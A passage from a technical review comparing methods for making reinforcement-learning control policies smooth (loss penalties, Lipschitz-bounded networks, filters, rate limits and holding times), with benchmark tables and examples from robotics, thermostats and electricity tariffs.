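For example, suppose two states lead to s′ equally often, and the policy takes actions 0.2 and 0.6 in them and 0.5 in s′. The squared changes are 0.09 and 0.01, so L_T is their mean, 0.05. If we pick two of the earlier states independently, their actions differ half the time, by 0.4, so L_S is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08, which is below the limit of 0.10. Pulling both actions towards 0.5 also pulls them towards each other.

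The proof does not cover states that are merely close together. If every state can be reached from only one other, L_S is zero whatever the policy does, and the limit has no practical use. Ahn and colleagues suppose that nearby states often share possible next states, and their measurements are mostly consistent with this. Their policies were about as insensitive to noise as several policies with explicit spatial penalties, except for SAC on LunarLander. Adding noise to the next state during training reduced the sensitivity further but also reduced performance.

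### How strong should the penalty be?

A strong penalty at the start of training can stop a policy from finding good actions. CATS, the method by Ahn and colleagues, therefore increases the penalty's weight linearly from zero at the first training step to its full value at the last. The SAC results in the table are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Ant: return, Sm | Hopper: return, Sm | Walker: return, Sm |
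|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3,656, 2.286 | 2,656, 1.507 | 4,189, 1.268 |
| CAPS | 3,482, 2.264 | 2,856, 1.235 | 4,651, 1.178 |
| L2C2 | 2,927, 2.276 | 2,965, 1.249 | 4,413, 1.081 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,609, 1.940 | 2,978, 0.898 | 4,381, 0.905 |
| ASAP | 3,588, 1.383 | 3,014, 0.655 | 4,466, 0.795 |
| CATS | 4,251, 0.557 | 3,046, 0.259 | 4,714, 0.419 |

CATS has the best average in every column. Its lead in smoothness is far larger than the variation between runs. The gain in return on Ant is less certain, because the 95% margins are ±675 without a penalty and ±471 with CATS.

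To see what the gradual increase contributes, Ahn and colleagues also kept the weight constant. For SAC on Ant, they found:

| Weight during training | Return | Sm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the final weight throughout | 3,129 | 0.532 |
| The full weight throughout | 2,572 | 0.290 |
| Rising from zero to the full weight | 4,251 | 0.557 |

Increasing the weight gradually protected the return, but the smoothness of the actions did not depend on it. Even the constant half weight gave a far lower Sm than any of the older methods, so much of CATS's lead in smoothness must come from applying the 2020 temporal penalty more strongly.

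Ko, Goo and Hong (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *DAMPER*. They trained TD3 with a single temporal penalty at 20 different constant weights and compared the results with CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS, ASAP and PAVE, the method from the previous section that smooths the critic. On Ant, a weight of 0.75 gave a higher return and a lower Sm than all five. On Hopper, a weight of 0.8 beat four of them on both measures. On Walker, however, the smoothest single-penalty policy had a return of 4,293, while the five other methods had returns between 4,880 and 5,046.

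DAMPER changes how training combines two update directions, one that increases the critic's estimate and one that reduces the temporal penalty. If they conflict, DAMPER removes the part of the second that points against the first. It can then lengthen what is left of the second so that a weak smoothing signal still has an effect.

Suppose the policy has two adjustable numbers. The critic's direction is (1, 0) and the smoothing direction is (−0.3, 0.4). Adding them gives (0.7, 0.4), which slows progress on the critic's estimate. DAMPER drops the −0.3. At its strongest setting, it also doubles the remaining 0.4, because the smoothing direction was half as long as the critic's, and the update becomes (1, 0.8).

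Ko and colleagues proved that a small enough step in this direction always improves the critic's current estimate. The proof covers one update with a fixed critic, and the actual return can still fall. On Hopper with TD3, DAMPER reduced Sm from 3.061 to 0.240, but the return fell from 3,604 to 3,078. Without the projection, Sm dropped to 0.053 and the return to 317, so Sm alone is not enough to judge a policy.

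A small trial also tested CATS on a real robot arm, with no smoothing penalty in the reward. The arm had to hold its tip within 10 cm of a target for one second. It succeeded on 72% of 36 targets with CATS, 50% with CAPS and 8% with plain PPO. In a cube-placing task with ten attempts per method, CAPS succeeded six times, CATS five times and PPO four times. All three methods had almost always succeeded in simulation, so smoothing closed only part of the gap between simulation and the real arm.

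### A larger test on a humanoid

The most direct comparison of reward and loss penalties comes from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-WBC*. They trained policies to make a simulated 80 kg humanoid from the company XPENG copy recorded human movements. The training data was 55,482 clips, 176 hours in total. The table shows success on a random sample of new clips and on a harder set with more turning, squatting and reaching. The action rate is the mean squared change in action.

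| Where the penalty was | Success, random clips | Success, hard clips | Position error, hard clips | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 70.4 mm | 0.54 |
| Nowhere | 99.46% | 95.33% | 66.7 mm | 1.46 |
| In the loss (CAPS, temporal only) | 98.75% | 93.30% | 66.6 mm | 0.85 |
| In the loss (Grad-CAPS) | 98.95% | 93.39% | 69.2 mm | 0.56 |

The reward penalty gave the lowest action rate but reduced success on the hard clips by 3.5 percentage points. Grad-CAPS was almost as smooth by that measure and reduced success by 1.9 points. It was slightly smoother than the reward penalty when measured by the share of the action's energy at high frequencies. CAPS kept the position error as low as with no penalty but left more jitter.

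Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss therefore seems to recover part of the lost accuracy. However, the reward version also penalized effort, such as high torque, which may explain some of the lost success. The paper's table also labels the two loss-penalty policies as "experts", a kind of policy that elsewhere in the study receives extra information from the simulator. Jiang and colleagues did three training runs per method and have not yet published systematic results from the real robot.

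Loss penalties have two further limits. After a last round of training without any smoothing penalty, the finished controller's action rate rose from 0.66 to 1.03, so a policy that keeps learning after its release would probably need the penalty throughout. Some movements also showed a slow sway, which remained when Jiang and colleagues increased the penalty. Slow oscillation adds little to these penalties, as with the step-to-step measures in the second section, so the penalties would also do little about a slowly drifting tariff.

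### How far can these comparisons be trusted?

The finding that penalties reduce chatter is well supported, because laboratories in several countries have reproduced it with different algorithms and on real machines. The evidence for how the methods rank is much weaker.

The methods in these comparisons are rarely tuned equally. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS but ran CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP with settings collected for the ASAP paper. Ko and colleagues took most settings for the competing methods from the PAVE paper but chose DAMPER's separately for each task. They ran CAPS with a temporal weight of 0.1 on five of six tasks, although the best results in their own search came at 0.75 and 0.8. Their single-penalty result, by contrast, is biased in the penalty's favor, because they picked the best of 20 weights after seeing the scores.

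Authorship overlaps as well. ASAP, PAVE and CATS come from one laboratory at Kyung Hee University, and Kobayashi wrote both versions of L2C2. Ko and colleagues work elsewhere, and ASAP did far less well in their hands. The table shows how much ASAP reduced SAC's Sm in three papers:

| Task | Kwak and Hwang | Ahn and colleagues (same laboratory) | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 29% | 40% | 11% |
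| Hopper | 42% | 57% | 10% |
| Walker | 30% | 37% | 2% increase |

PAVE's reported improvement on Walker with TD3 also failed to replicate. Its paper reported that Sm fell from 1.990 to 1.272, but Ko and colleagues measured 1.937 without PAVE and 1.991 with it. They followed PAVE's published code and settings, so the difference may come from small details of training or from chance. The large leads of DAMPER and CATS deserve the same caution until another group repeats their tests.

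The number of training runs also matters more for return than for smoothness. Ko and colleagues used five runs per method. Plain TD3's return on Ant averaged 4,749 with a standard deviation of 1,226 between runs, so the average is uncertain by about 550. DAMPER's apparent gain of 532 is smaller than that uncertainty. Kobayashi and Yamanaka set a better example by using 20 runs and significance tests.

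None of these studies tested a policy that sets prices or decides how much each power station generates. The basic method would be easy to apply to such policies, since it needs only adjustable actions and a record of consecutive states. But the penalty's effect on return might not carry over, because there are good reasons to change a tariff every day.

Suppose the cost of supply calls for a price rise of 20 cents at 5 pm. The squared penalty in DAMPER and CATS is four times as large for a single jump as for a rise of 5 cents an hour over four hours. It therefore pushes the policy to start raising the price before the peak or finish late, although the cost of supply justifies neither. Customers might also prefer one clear change to four. For a tariff with a regular daily pattern, it would make more sense to penalize departures from the previous day's price at the same hour, so that the usual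 evening rise incurs no penalty.

These penalties are averaged over the training data, so a utility's policy can have a low average penalty and still make a very large change on an unusual day, such as the first heatwave after the training data ends.

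## Does limiting a policy's sensitivity to its inputs work?

Smoothing penalties act only on states in the training data, so they don't guarantee smooth decisions in new conditions, such as the first heatwave after training. A limit on the policy's Lipschitz constant holds for every possible observation if the network's structure enforces it. Such limits do not ensure that the closed loop settles, but in simulated tests they made policies much more tolerant of noise and short delays. They reduced return only slightly as long as the limit was not too tight and the network was well designed.

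### Global and local constants

A policy π has a Lipschitz bound of γ if every pair of observations x and y satisfies

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ γ·‖x − y‖

The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest γ for which this is true. A local constant applies only to pairs near a particular observation. For example, if a heater's gain is 0.5 within one degree of its target and 3 further away, its local constant near the target is 0.5 and its global constant is 3.

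With a guaranteed bound, a utility could promise a limit on how much a forecast error changes its price. If its tariff can change by at most 0.05 cents per megawatt of forecast demand, a 20-megawatt error can change the price by at most 1 cent.

### Why the constant is hard to calculate

A network alternates between layers of weights, which multiply and add numbers, and functions called activations. A common activation, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it never enlarges the difference between two inputs. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply that difference. A network with ReLU activations can therefore multiply the difference by at most the product of its layers' norms.

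This product can be far too high. Suppose a network controls the heaters in two rooms, and each layer multiplies the two temperature errors separately:

| | First room | Second room | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second layer | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product of the two layers' norms is 4, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1 because the layers stretch their inputs along different directions. With three such pairs in a row, the product is 64 and the true constant is still 1.

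Finding the exact Lipschitz constant would require considering the different patterns of which ReLUs pass a signal and which output zero. Each pattern has its own slopes, and 64 ReLUs have up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) note in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so every known algorithm can take impractically long on large networks. Researchers therefore calculate an upper bound from the weights, and get a lower bound by searching for two nearby observations that lead to very different actions.

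### Which methods guarantee a limit?

Spectral normalization divides each layer's weights by the layer's norm, so that no layer can enlarge a difference between its inputs, and then scales the result to the chosen limit. In the two-room network, it divides both layers' weights by 2. The guaranteed limit becomes 1, but the actual sensitivity falls to 0.25. Training could find other weights that bring the sensitivity closer to the limit, but it may not. *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (2019) explains that limiting each layer is stricter than limiting their product, because it rules out a large weight followed by a small one.

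The Sandwich layer allows that combination. With one hidden unit, it calculates

g(x) = √2·A·ψ·σ(√2·B·x/ψ + b), where A² + B² = 1

Here σ is the activation, b is an adjustable constant and ψ is any positive number. The slope is at most 2AB, which cannot exceed 1 when A² + B² = 1. ψ cancels out, so one weight can be ten times larger if the other is ten times smaller. The two-room network fits this form, which guarantees a slope of at most 1 without reducing the network's sensitivity.

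Other layers also guarantee a limit on sensitivity. Cayley layers preserve the length of every difference between inputs, and AOL layers nearly do. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) describes a similar design that sorts numbers instead of setting the negative ones to zero.

Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, took a different approach and adjusted the slope at each observation. As Christmann and colleagues describe it, the output is

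y = K(x)·f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

where f is an ordinary network, ∇f is its Jacobian, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and K(x) is a limit that a second network learns. If f is a straight line near x and K is constant, the slope is almost exactly K. But if f bends, the divisor changes too. For example, with f(x) = sin x and K = 1, the output is roughly tan x, whose slope at x = 1 is 3.4. LipsNet therefore controls sensitivity without strictly guaranteeing a limit. It also has to calculate the Jacobian every time it acts, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider a poor fit for robots with small computers.

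Its successor, *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), treats noise and sensitivity separately. The first layer splits the observations into frequencies and multiplies each frequency by a learned weight to suppress those that are mostly noise. The second layer turns the filtered observations into an action, and training penalizes the size of that layer's Jacobian.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, proposed an even simpler method, LCP, which leaves the network unchanged. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

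penalty = average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

This penalty measures how quickly the probability of an action changes with the state. For a policy that draws a single action from a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation σ and a centre that moves with slope m as the state changes, the penalty is m²/σ². Training can therefore reduce it by making the policy less sensitive or more random. LCP takes only a few lines of code, and researchers still use it for humanoid robots, as in *DAMP* (2026).

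| Method | What it limits | Guarantee for the whole policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization, every layer | Each layer's norm | Yes, but often very loose |
| Spectral normalization, last layer only | The last layer's norm | No |
| Cayley and AOL layers | Each layer's norm | Yes |
| Sandwich layers | The combined effect of neighbouring weights | Yes |
| LipsNet | The slope at the current observation | Not strictly |
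| LipsNet++ and LCP | Average sensitivity during training | No |

### Tests on a pendulum and on Pong

Barbara and colleagues found that limiting a policy's sensitivity hardly hurt its performance at swinging up a pendulum, even though the best way to do this involves sudden reversals of torque. A Sandwich network with a sensitivity limit of 4 had an average reward of −157, against −153 for an ordinary network.

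The two policies differed when conditions got worse. With readings 0.1 seconds late, the limited policy could keep the pendulum upright, but the ordinary one could not. The limited policy also kept it upright, with slight oscillation, under an adversarial attack that chose small sensor errors to do as much damage as possible, while the ordinary policy failed again. The result for late readings fits the thermostat example, where a lower gain tolerates more delay. Loosening the limit gradually removed the benefit, and tightening it to 3 made control worse.

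Barbara and colleagues compared several kinds of layer on the video game Pong. Scores range from −21 to 21. The last two columns show the amount of random noise and the strength of attack needed to make the policy lose.

| Network | Guaranteed limit | Highest sensitivity found | Score | Noise to beat it | Attack to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
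| Spectral normalization | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | Over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

The policy trained using spectral normalization with a limit of 20 lost almost every point, while a Sandwich network with nearly the same measured sensitivity won almost all of them. Low sensitivity therefore cannot explain the loss of normal performance. A more likely cause is the way spectral normalization restricts the weights. Spectral normalization also made training extremely slow, so some of these policies might have improved with longer training.

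These experiments measured robustness rather than smoothness, and each Pong result is an average over only four training runs. They show that a well-designed limit makes a policy react less to noise, but they are only indirect evidence that it reduces chatter.

### Penalties, constrained networks and hybrids

Christmann and colleagues measured smoothness directly. They trained policies with PPO on eight simulated tasks, nine times each, and compared two penalties from the previous section (CAPS and L2C2), three constrained networks and two hybrids. The table shows results for three of the tasks: a robot hand turning a cube, a four-legged robot standing on its hind legs, and LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land.

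| Method | Hand: return, Sm | Handstand: return, Sm | LunarLander: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 5,025, 1.82 | 3.37, 0.64 | 170 |
| CAPS | 4,421, 1.63 | 3.35, 0.63 | −117 |
| L2C2 | 5,190, 1.64 | 3.41, 0.56 | 192 |
| Spectral normalization, last layer | 166, 0.09 | 3.37, 0.58 | −126 |
| LipsNet | 4,784, 1.77 | 3.40, 0.55 | 114 |
| LipsNet with L2C2 | 4,913, 1.57 | 3.45, 0.46 | −281 |

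With spectral normalization, the hand's actions were extremely smooth, but the policy had hardly learned to turn the cube. LipsNet alone gave inconsistent results. On Pendulum, its average Sm was 0.94, compared with 0.77 with no smoothing.

Christmann and colleagues recommend a hybrid of LipsNet and L2C2. They report that it is 26.8% smoother than using no smoothing method, with a worst-case loss of return of 2.8%. The hybrid is promising, but "worst-case" is too strong. Both figures exclude Ant and LunarLander, where results varied widely between methods. On LunarLander, the hybrid's return fell from 170 to −281, perhaps because the policy became smooth too early in training to learn how to land. Even among the six tasks included in the average, the published returns for Reacher imply a loss of 3.6%.

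On a real four-legged robot, all the methods performed the tasks about equally well. L2C2 and the hybrid with L2C2 were the smoothest, but in two of the three tasks several other methods were less smooth than the ordinary policy. That policy had trained with randomly varied friction, masses and sensor errors, which made it smoother without any limit on sensitivity. When someone picked the robot up or turned it over, the ordinary policy sometimes produced sudden bursts of oscillation, whereas the hybrid stopped moving until the robot was back on its feet.

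### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) compared spectral normalization with LCP's penalty on a humanoid robot. Spectral normalization needed less graphics memory because it does not differentiate the policy's gradient, but the policy failed to learn when the limit was too tight. Smoothness in simulation also did not always predict how much the real robot vibrated.

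LCP does not reliably protect against noise. When Kobayashi and Yamanaka added small errors to the observations of a cart balancing a double pendulum, LCP caused jitter with one of their two algorithms. They attribute this to LCP smoothing the policy only over extremely small changes in the observation, so a typical sensor error can still change the action a lot.

Ahn and colleagues tested LipsNet++ with two algorithms. Each cell gives the result without it and then with it.

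| Task | PPO: return | PPO: Sm | SAC: return | SAC: Sm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,411, 2,297 | 1.46, 0.27 | 3,656, 4,283 | 2.29, 2.26 |
| Hopper | 2,658, 1,878 | 1.16, 0.54 | 2,656, 2,570 | 1.51, 0.89 |
| Walker | 3,510, 2,344 | 1.68, 0.99 | 4,189, 4,419 | 1.27, 1.09 |
| LunarLander | 221, 135 | 0.21, 0.14 | 276, 260 | 0.42, 0.36 |
| Pendulum | −218, −671 | 0.47, 0.55 | −149, −148 | 0.98, 0.69 |

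LipsNet++ made the actions smoother in nine of the ten cases. With PPO, it also reduced the average return on four of the five tasks, but with SAC it reduced return only slightly. Its advantage was clearer under heavy noise. For SAC on Walker, with errors of up to 50% of each quantity's normal spread, the return was 3,692 with LipsNet++, 2,902 without it, and 3,583 with CATS, the paper's own method.

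### What if the policy needs to react sharply?

A single limit on sensitivity applies to every change in the observations, including those that call for a drastic response. Suppose a power grid normally runs at 50 hertz, and a policy should disconnect 20% of customers if the frequency drops from 49.0 to 48.9. That requires a sensitivity of 200 percentage points per hertz. Under a limit of 20, the policy has to spread the same response over 1 hertz. It can start disconnecting customers at 49.9 hertz, when nothing is seriously wrong, or wait until 49.0 and finish at 48.0, which may be too late.

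Ahn and colleagues found some support for this objection when they compared policies at equal levels of smoothness on Hopper and Walker. When smoothing was strong, penalizing changes in action over time preserved much more return than LipsNet++ or penalizing differences in action between nearby states. They attribute this to the temporal penalty acting only in the direction the system is moving. The advantage is smaller in an emergency, because a sudden drop in frequency is also a change over time, and the temporal penalty limits the policy's response to it.

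Some systems even need a minimum sensitivity. Suppose an error grows by 20% at each step unless the policy corrects it:

e(t+1) = 1.2·e(t) − k·e(t)

The error shrinks only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2, so a policy with k limited to 0.1 cannot reduce it. An upright pendulum and a standing robot are both unstable in this way, which may be why overly tight limits made them harder to control.

One reply is to use local limits. The grid policy could have a limit of 20 at most frequencies and 200 between 48.9 and 49.0 hertz. LipsNet learns such a limit through K(x), and *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* similarly uses a second network to balance performance against robustness. But the policy is then sensitive to noise where mistakes do the most harm. Around 48.95 hertz, a measurement error of 0.01 hertz would change the disconnected share by 2 percentage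 points. A learned limit may also prevent a sharp response to an emergency that was missing from the training data.

Another option is to set different limits for different inputs. The grid policy could respond weakly to noisy frequency readings but strongly to a reliable signal that a power station has shut down. If the network has a guaranteed sensitivity limit, this only requires rescaling the inputs. Dividing the frequency reading by ten before it enters the network makes the guaranteed limit for that input ten times lower and leaves the others unchanged. Someone still has to decide in advance which inputs should get a strong response.

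He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, developed direction-dependent limits for a humanoid robot. Their policy chooses target positions for the joints, and a simple controller pushes each joint towards its target with a fixed stiffness Kₚ. For a single joint, the effective stiffness, meaning how hard the joint pushes back when something moves it, is approximately

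K = Kₚ·(1 − αJ)

where J is the policy's sensitivity to the joint's position and α = 0.25. If Kₚ is 100, the effective stiffness is 100 when J = 0, 50 when J = 2 and 150 when J = −2. Forcing J towards zero therefore cannot make the joint softer than 100. To absorb a knock gently, the policy has to react more, by moving the target along with the joint.

He and Nakamura instead set a maximum stiffness for each direction. One setting let the robot's body yield far more easily sideways than vertically. They enforced these limits with a training penalty, which does not guarantee that the policy stays within them. The table shows the results for simulated walking, in the paper's scaled units.

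| Limit | Jitter of actions | Jitter of joint speeds | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.13 | 1.68 | 7.58 |
| The same in every direction | 3.52 | 1.74 | 5.09 |
| Different by direction (three settings) | 3.03 to 3.19 | 1.84 to 2.03 | 4.77 to 4.99 |

The directional limits gave the smoothest actions, but the joints themselves moved less smoothly. The uniform limit could hardly be tightened, because lowering it further made the robot unstable. On the real robot, He and Nakamura tied a 2.5 kg weight to one hand and dropped the weight. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds with a directional limit and 2.4 seconds with no limit. But the comparison policy lacked its usual penalty on jittery actions, so the gain might be smaller against a normal controller.

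### Why a slow oscillation can survive

A Lipschitz constant limits how much an observation error can change the action at a given moment. With a constant of 0.01, an error of 1 can change the action by at most 0.01. The constant does not limit the effect of feedback, in which the action changes the system, the system changes the next observation, and the policy responds again.

With hourly decisions and week-old readings, the thermostat is stable only up to a gain of about 0.009. A gain of 0.01 is an extremely low sensitivity, but it still produces a slowly growing oscillation. Each cycle lasts about 28 days, so the action changes each hour by only around 1% of the swing's height. Noise would have almost no effect on this policy, and its smoothness score would look excellent. A tariff based on week-old data could oscillate in the same way.

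Sometimes even a very low limit on sensitivity does not stop oscillation. The frictionless cart with no speed reading swings forever at any positive sensitivity k, and a smoother policy cannot make up for the missing reading. Lowering k only makes the swings slower, from about 6 seconds each at k = 1 to about 63 seconds at k = 0.01.

A proof that a loop settles must combine the limit on the policy with a model of the system, as some proofs of voltage stability in power grids do. Such proofs often use a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that must keep falling until the system reaches its target. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) learns these functions using layers with guaranteed limits on their sensitivity. For a tariff, the model would have to include how strongly and how quickly customers respond to the price.

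## Can filters, rate limits and holding times do the job instead?

An operator can also restrict the policy's actions directly, without changing the training objective. A utility could average its tariff policy's prices over several hours, cap each hourly change, or allow only one change a day. Most of these rules guarantee some limit on the actions, even on a day unlike any in the training data. But they change the system that the policy controls, so a policy that settled without a rule may oscillate with it.

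| Measure | What it guarantees | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | Fast alternation shrinks by a known factor | Slow swings; late reactions |
| Rate limit | No change exceeds the cap | Long swings at the maximum rate |
| Policy that outputs changes | The same, if the changes have a cap | Endless overshooting |
| Minimum holding time | A maximum number of changes | Large jumps; late reactions |
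| Learned inertia | Nothing for any single step | A change at any time |

### Filters reduce chatter but add delay

A low-pass filter weakens fast changes and lets slow ones through. A common kind, the exponential moving average, mixes the policy's output a(t) with the action applied at the previous step, u(t−1):

u(t) = βu(t−1) + (1 − β)a(t)

With β = 0.8, the filter turns a heater command that alternates between 30% and 50% into one that alternates between about 39% and 41%. It hardly changes slow oscillations, so a tariff that rises and falls once every 100 hours keeps 96% of its swing. The filter also delays a steadily rising command by four steps.

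The effect of this delay depends on the type of filter and the age of the readings. The table gives the largest gain at which the thermostat from the first section still settles. The last column is for a plain average of the nine most recent commands, which also delays a steady rise by four steps.

| Temperature readings | No filter | Exponential filter (β = 0.8) | Average of nine commands |
|---|---|---|---|
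| Current | 2 | 18 | 0.54 |
| One step late | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Two steps late | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The exponential filter applies a fifth of each new command at once, while the plain average applies only a ninth and gives the same weight to a command from eight steps ago. With a gain of 1, current readings and the exponential filter, a room that starts one degree too cold is almost half a degree too warm six steps later, and then the swings fade. The swings grow if the plain average is used under the same conditions.

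Mysore and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added filters to a trained network on their simple tracking task. A median filter and an exponential one caused slight overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which is a weighted average of a fixed number of recent actions, caused complete loss of control. They suggest that the network had fitted its training conditions too closely and overcompensated when the system responded differently. However, the ideal policy for their task is a gain of exactly 1, and the thermostat with that gain behaves much the same without any network. The choice of filter could therefore explain much of the result. They had also tuned the filters for a conventional controller. Their test is a good reason to check the whole loop before filtering a finished policy, but it provides little evidence about filters designed for the policy.

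Later work offers only indirect evidence. LipsNet++, from the previous section, usually made actions smoother, but it filters observations instead of actions and also penalizes sensitivity. In *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen accept that filtering actions may work in simple environments but argue, without testing it, that this quickly becomes cumbersome in realistic ones.

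### Why the policy must observe its previous action

A policy that trains with the filter in place can learn to allow for the delay, but only if it observes enough. Suppose the room is at its target temperature. It will overshoot if the heater's power is still fading from an earlier command, but not if the power is already zero. A policy that observes only the temperature cannot distinguish these cases. Its problem is no longer Markov, meaning that the current observation and action no longer determine the probabilities of what happens next.

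Adding u(t−1) to the observation solves this for the exponential filter. For the nine-command average, the observation must include the last eight commands. When Mysore and colleagues trained policies with a filter but without that history, the policies could fail to learn at all. With it, they learned some simple tasks but did not learn to fly the drone.

A policy that observes the filter's state can also learn to cancel part of the filtering by exaggerating its commands. For example, it can command a heater power of 1 to raise the actual power from 0 to 0.2 at once. If the reward favours fast changes, the filter then mainly limits how far the action can move per step.

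### A rate limit can move the problem

A rate limit, which power stations have for physical reasons, sets such a cap directly. The two-setting thermostat always commands +1 or −1. In a room that starts 2.05 degrees too cold, with no cap, the error falls to 0.05 in two steps and then alternates between 0.05 and −0.95. If the heater's power can change by at most 0.1 per step, it has climbed to 0.6 by the time the room passes its target, and it takes six more steps to return to zero. The room then swings indefinitely between 2.05 degrees too cold and 1.55 degrees too warm, once every 24 steps. The mean change of action is 20 times lower than without the cap, but the temperature strays much further from the target.

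The capped heater behaves like the frictionless cart from earlier sections, with power in place of speed. A policy that observes the heater's current power can start to reduce it before the room reaches the target. The best policy may still use bang-bang control, but on the power's rate of change rather than the power itself. If the reward is minus the squared temperature error, choosing that rate is Fuller's problem again, so the best solution switches ever faster.

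Kim, Shin and Yang (2020), in *Hamilton—Jacobi Deep Q-Learning for Deterministic Continuous-Time Systems with Lipschitz Continuous Controls*, met this problem in a learning algorithm. In continuous time, the differences in Q between actions, which shrink with the time step, disappear altogether. To make Q useful, Kim and colleagues cap the action's rate of change at L. The current action becomes part of the state, and the decision is its rate of change, b. Moving the action at rate b raises Q at the rate ∇ₐQ·b, where ∇ₐQ is the slope of Q with respect to the action. This is linear in b, so the best choice is always the full rate in the direction of the slope:

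da/dt = L·∇ₐQ/‖∇ₐQ‖

The algorithm needs no policy network, because the critic's slope gives the direction of each step. But the steps don't shrink near the best value. If Q = −(a − 0.5)² and each step has size 0.1, an action at 0.48 jumps to 0.58, then back to 0.48, and keeps alternating forever.

Kim and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying each step by a smoothing function such as tanh(‖∇ₐQ‖/L), which is close to zero where the slope is small. With L = 1, the first step in the example shrinks from 0.1 to 0.004. On a simulated control problem with 20 state variables, the smoothing removed the wobble in the actions and had only a small effect on the state. But its strength depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 100 makes Q 100 times steeper, which brings the first step back to almost 0.1.

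The cap also needs tuning. On a swimming robot, Kim and colleagues got the lowest return with L = 1, which didn't allow fast enough changes. Values of 10 and 20 worked about equally well, and 40 was slightly worse, which they attribute to large and frequent switches.

### Policies that output changes

The policy can also output a change, which the program adds to the previous action. De Cooman and colleagues describe this as derivative control, in which summing the changes smooths out rough outputs. In a room that leaks heat, such a policy can also hold the heater at 40% power with no temperature error, whereas a proportional thermostat needs some error to keep the heater on.

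Reusing an old rule in this way can be a mistake. If the thermostat's output k·e(t) becomes a change in power instead of a level, the error follows

e(t+1) = (2 − k)·e(t) − e(t−1)

For any gain between 0 and 4, the room oscillates without settling. To prevent this, the policy again has to observe its current power. For example, the change e(t) − u(t−1) sets the power to e(t) and removes the error in one step.

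### Holding times and the pandemic study

A minimum holding time limits how often the action changes but not how far. It can also destabilize a policy trained without it. A thermostat with a gain of 0.5 halves the error at every step, but if it has to keep each setting for five steps, it multiplies the error by 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5 over each five-step hold. With a holding time of n steps, the largest stable gain falls from 2 to 2/n.

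However, acting less often can help in training. Mysore and colleagues found that networks seemed more prone to rough control when they could act much faster than the system responds.

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) used holding times in a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. Learned policies for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. set the strictness of public health measures at one of ten levels. A federal policy set direct payments of up to about $55 per person per day. Each step was a day, and training episodes lasted 540 days. After changing its level, a state had to keep the new one for 28 days. The federal policy updated payments every 90 days.

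The study gives realism and real-world viability as the reasons for these limits. It argues that government policy should not change too often or too dramatically, and compares this with economic models in which prices adjust slowly. Delay may be another reason. In the simulation, a change in strictness affected transmission only after 29 days, so a state free to act daily could have reacted many times to the same rise in infections before its first change had any effect.

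In the simulation, the learned policies scored 4.7% higher on federal welfare, a weighted mix of deaths and economic output, than the measures governments actually took. But Trott and colleagues report no run without the holding times, so their results do not show how much the holding times reduced welfare or whether the policies would have oscillated without them. The 28-day rule still allowed a state to jump from the lowest level to the highest in one day.

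### Learning when to repeat an action

Instead of a fixed holding time, the Policy Inertia Controller in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* learns when to repeat the last action. It works with a fixed list of actions, such as "change lane" or "brake". With μ as the learned weight on repetition, the final policy is

μ × (repeat the last action) + (1 − μ) × (ordinary policy)

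The combined policy repeats the previous action with probability μ and otherwise follows the ordinary policy. If μ is 0.8 and the ordinary policy would change the action with probability 0.5, the combined policy changes it with probability 0.1. In a simulated overtaking task, μ was high when the ordinary policy was about to make a needless lane change and low when the change was necessary.

The paper proves that for any ordinary policy, some choice of μ gives no more changes of action and no lower return. However, setting μ = 0 everywhere meets both conditions trivially, because it leaves the policy unchanged. The experiments are better evidence. On four driving tasks and four Atari games, the combined policy changed its action less often than two standard algorithms, with similar returns. Setting a high minimum for μ reduced the changes further but also lowered the return.

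The paper also tested policies that chose whether to hold each action for one, two, four or eight steps. These policies switched less than ordinary ones but got less reward than the inertia method after the same amount of training. Subtracting 0.05 from the reward for each change of action worked on the overtaking task but backfired at an intersection, where rewards were sparse. This is some direct evidence for the warning about sparse rewards that Ahn and colleagues repeated.

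### What does it cost to learn with few changes?

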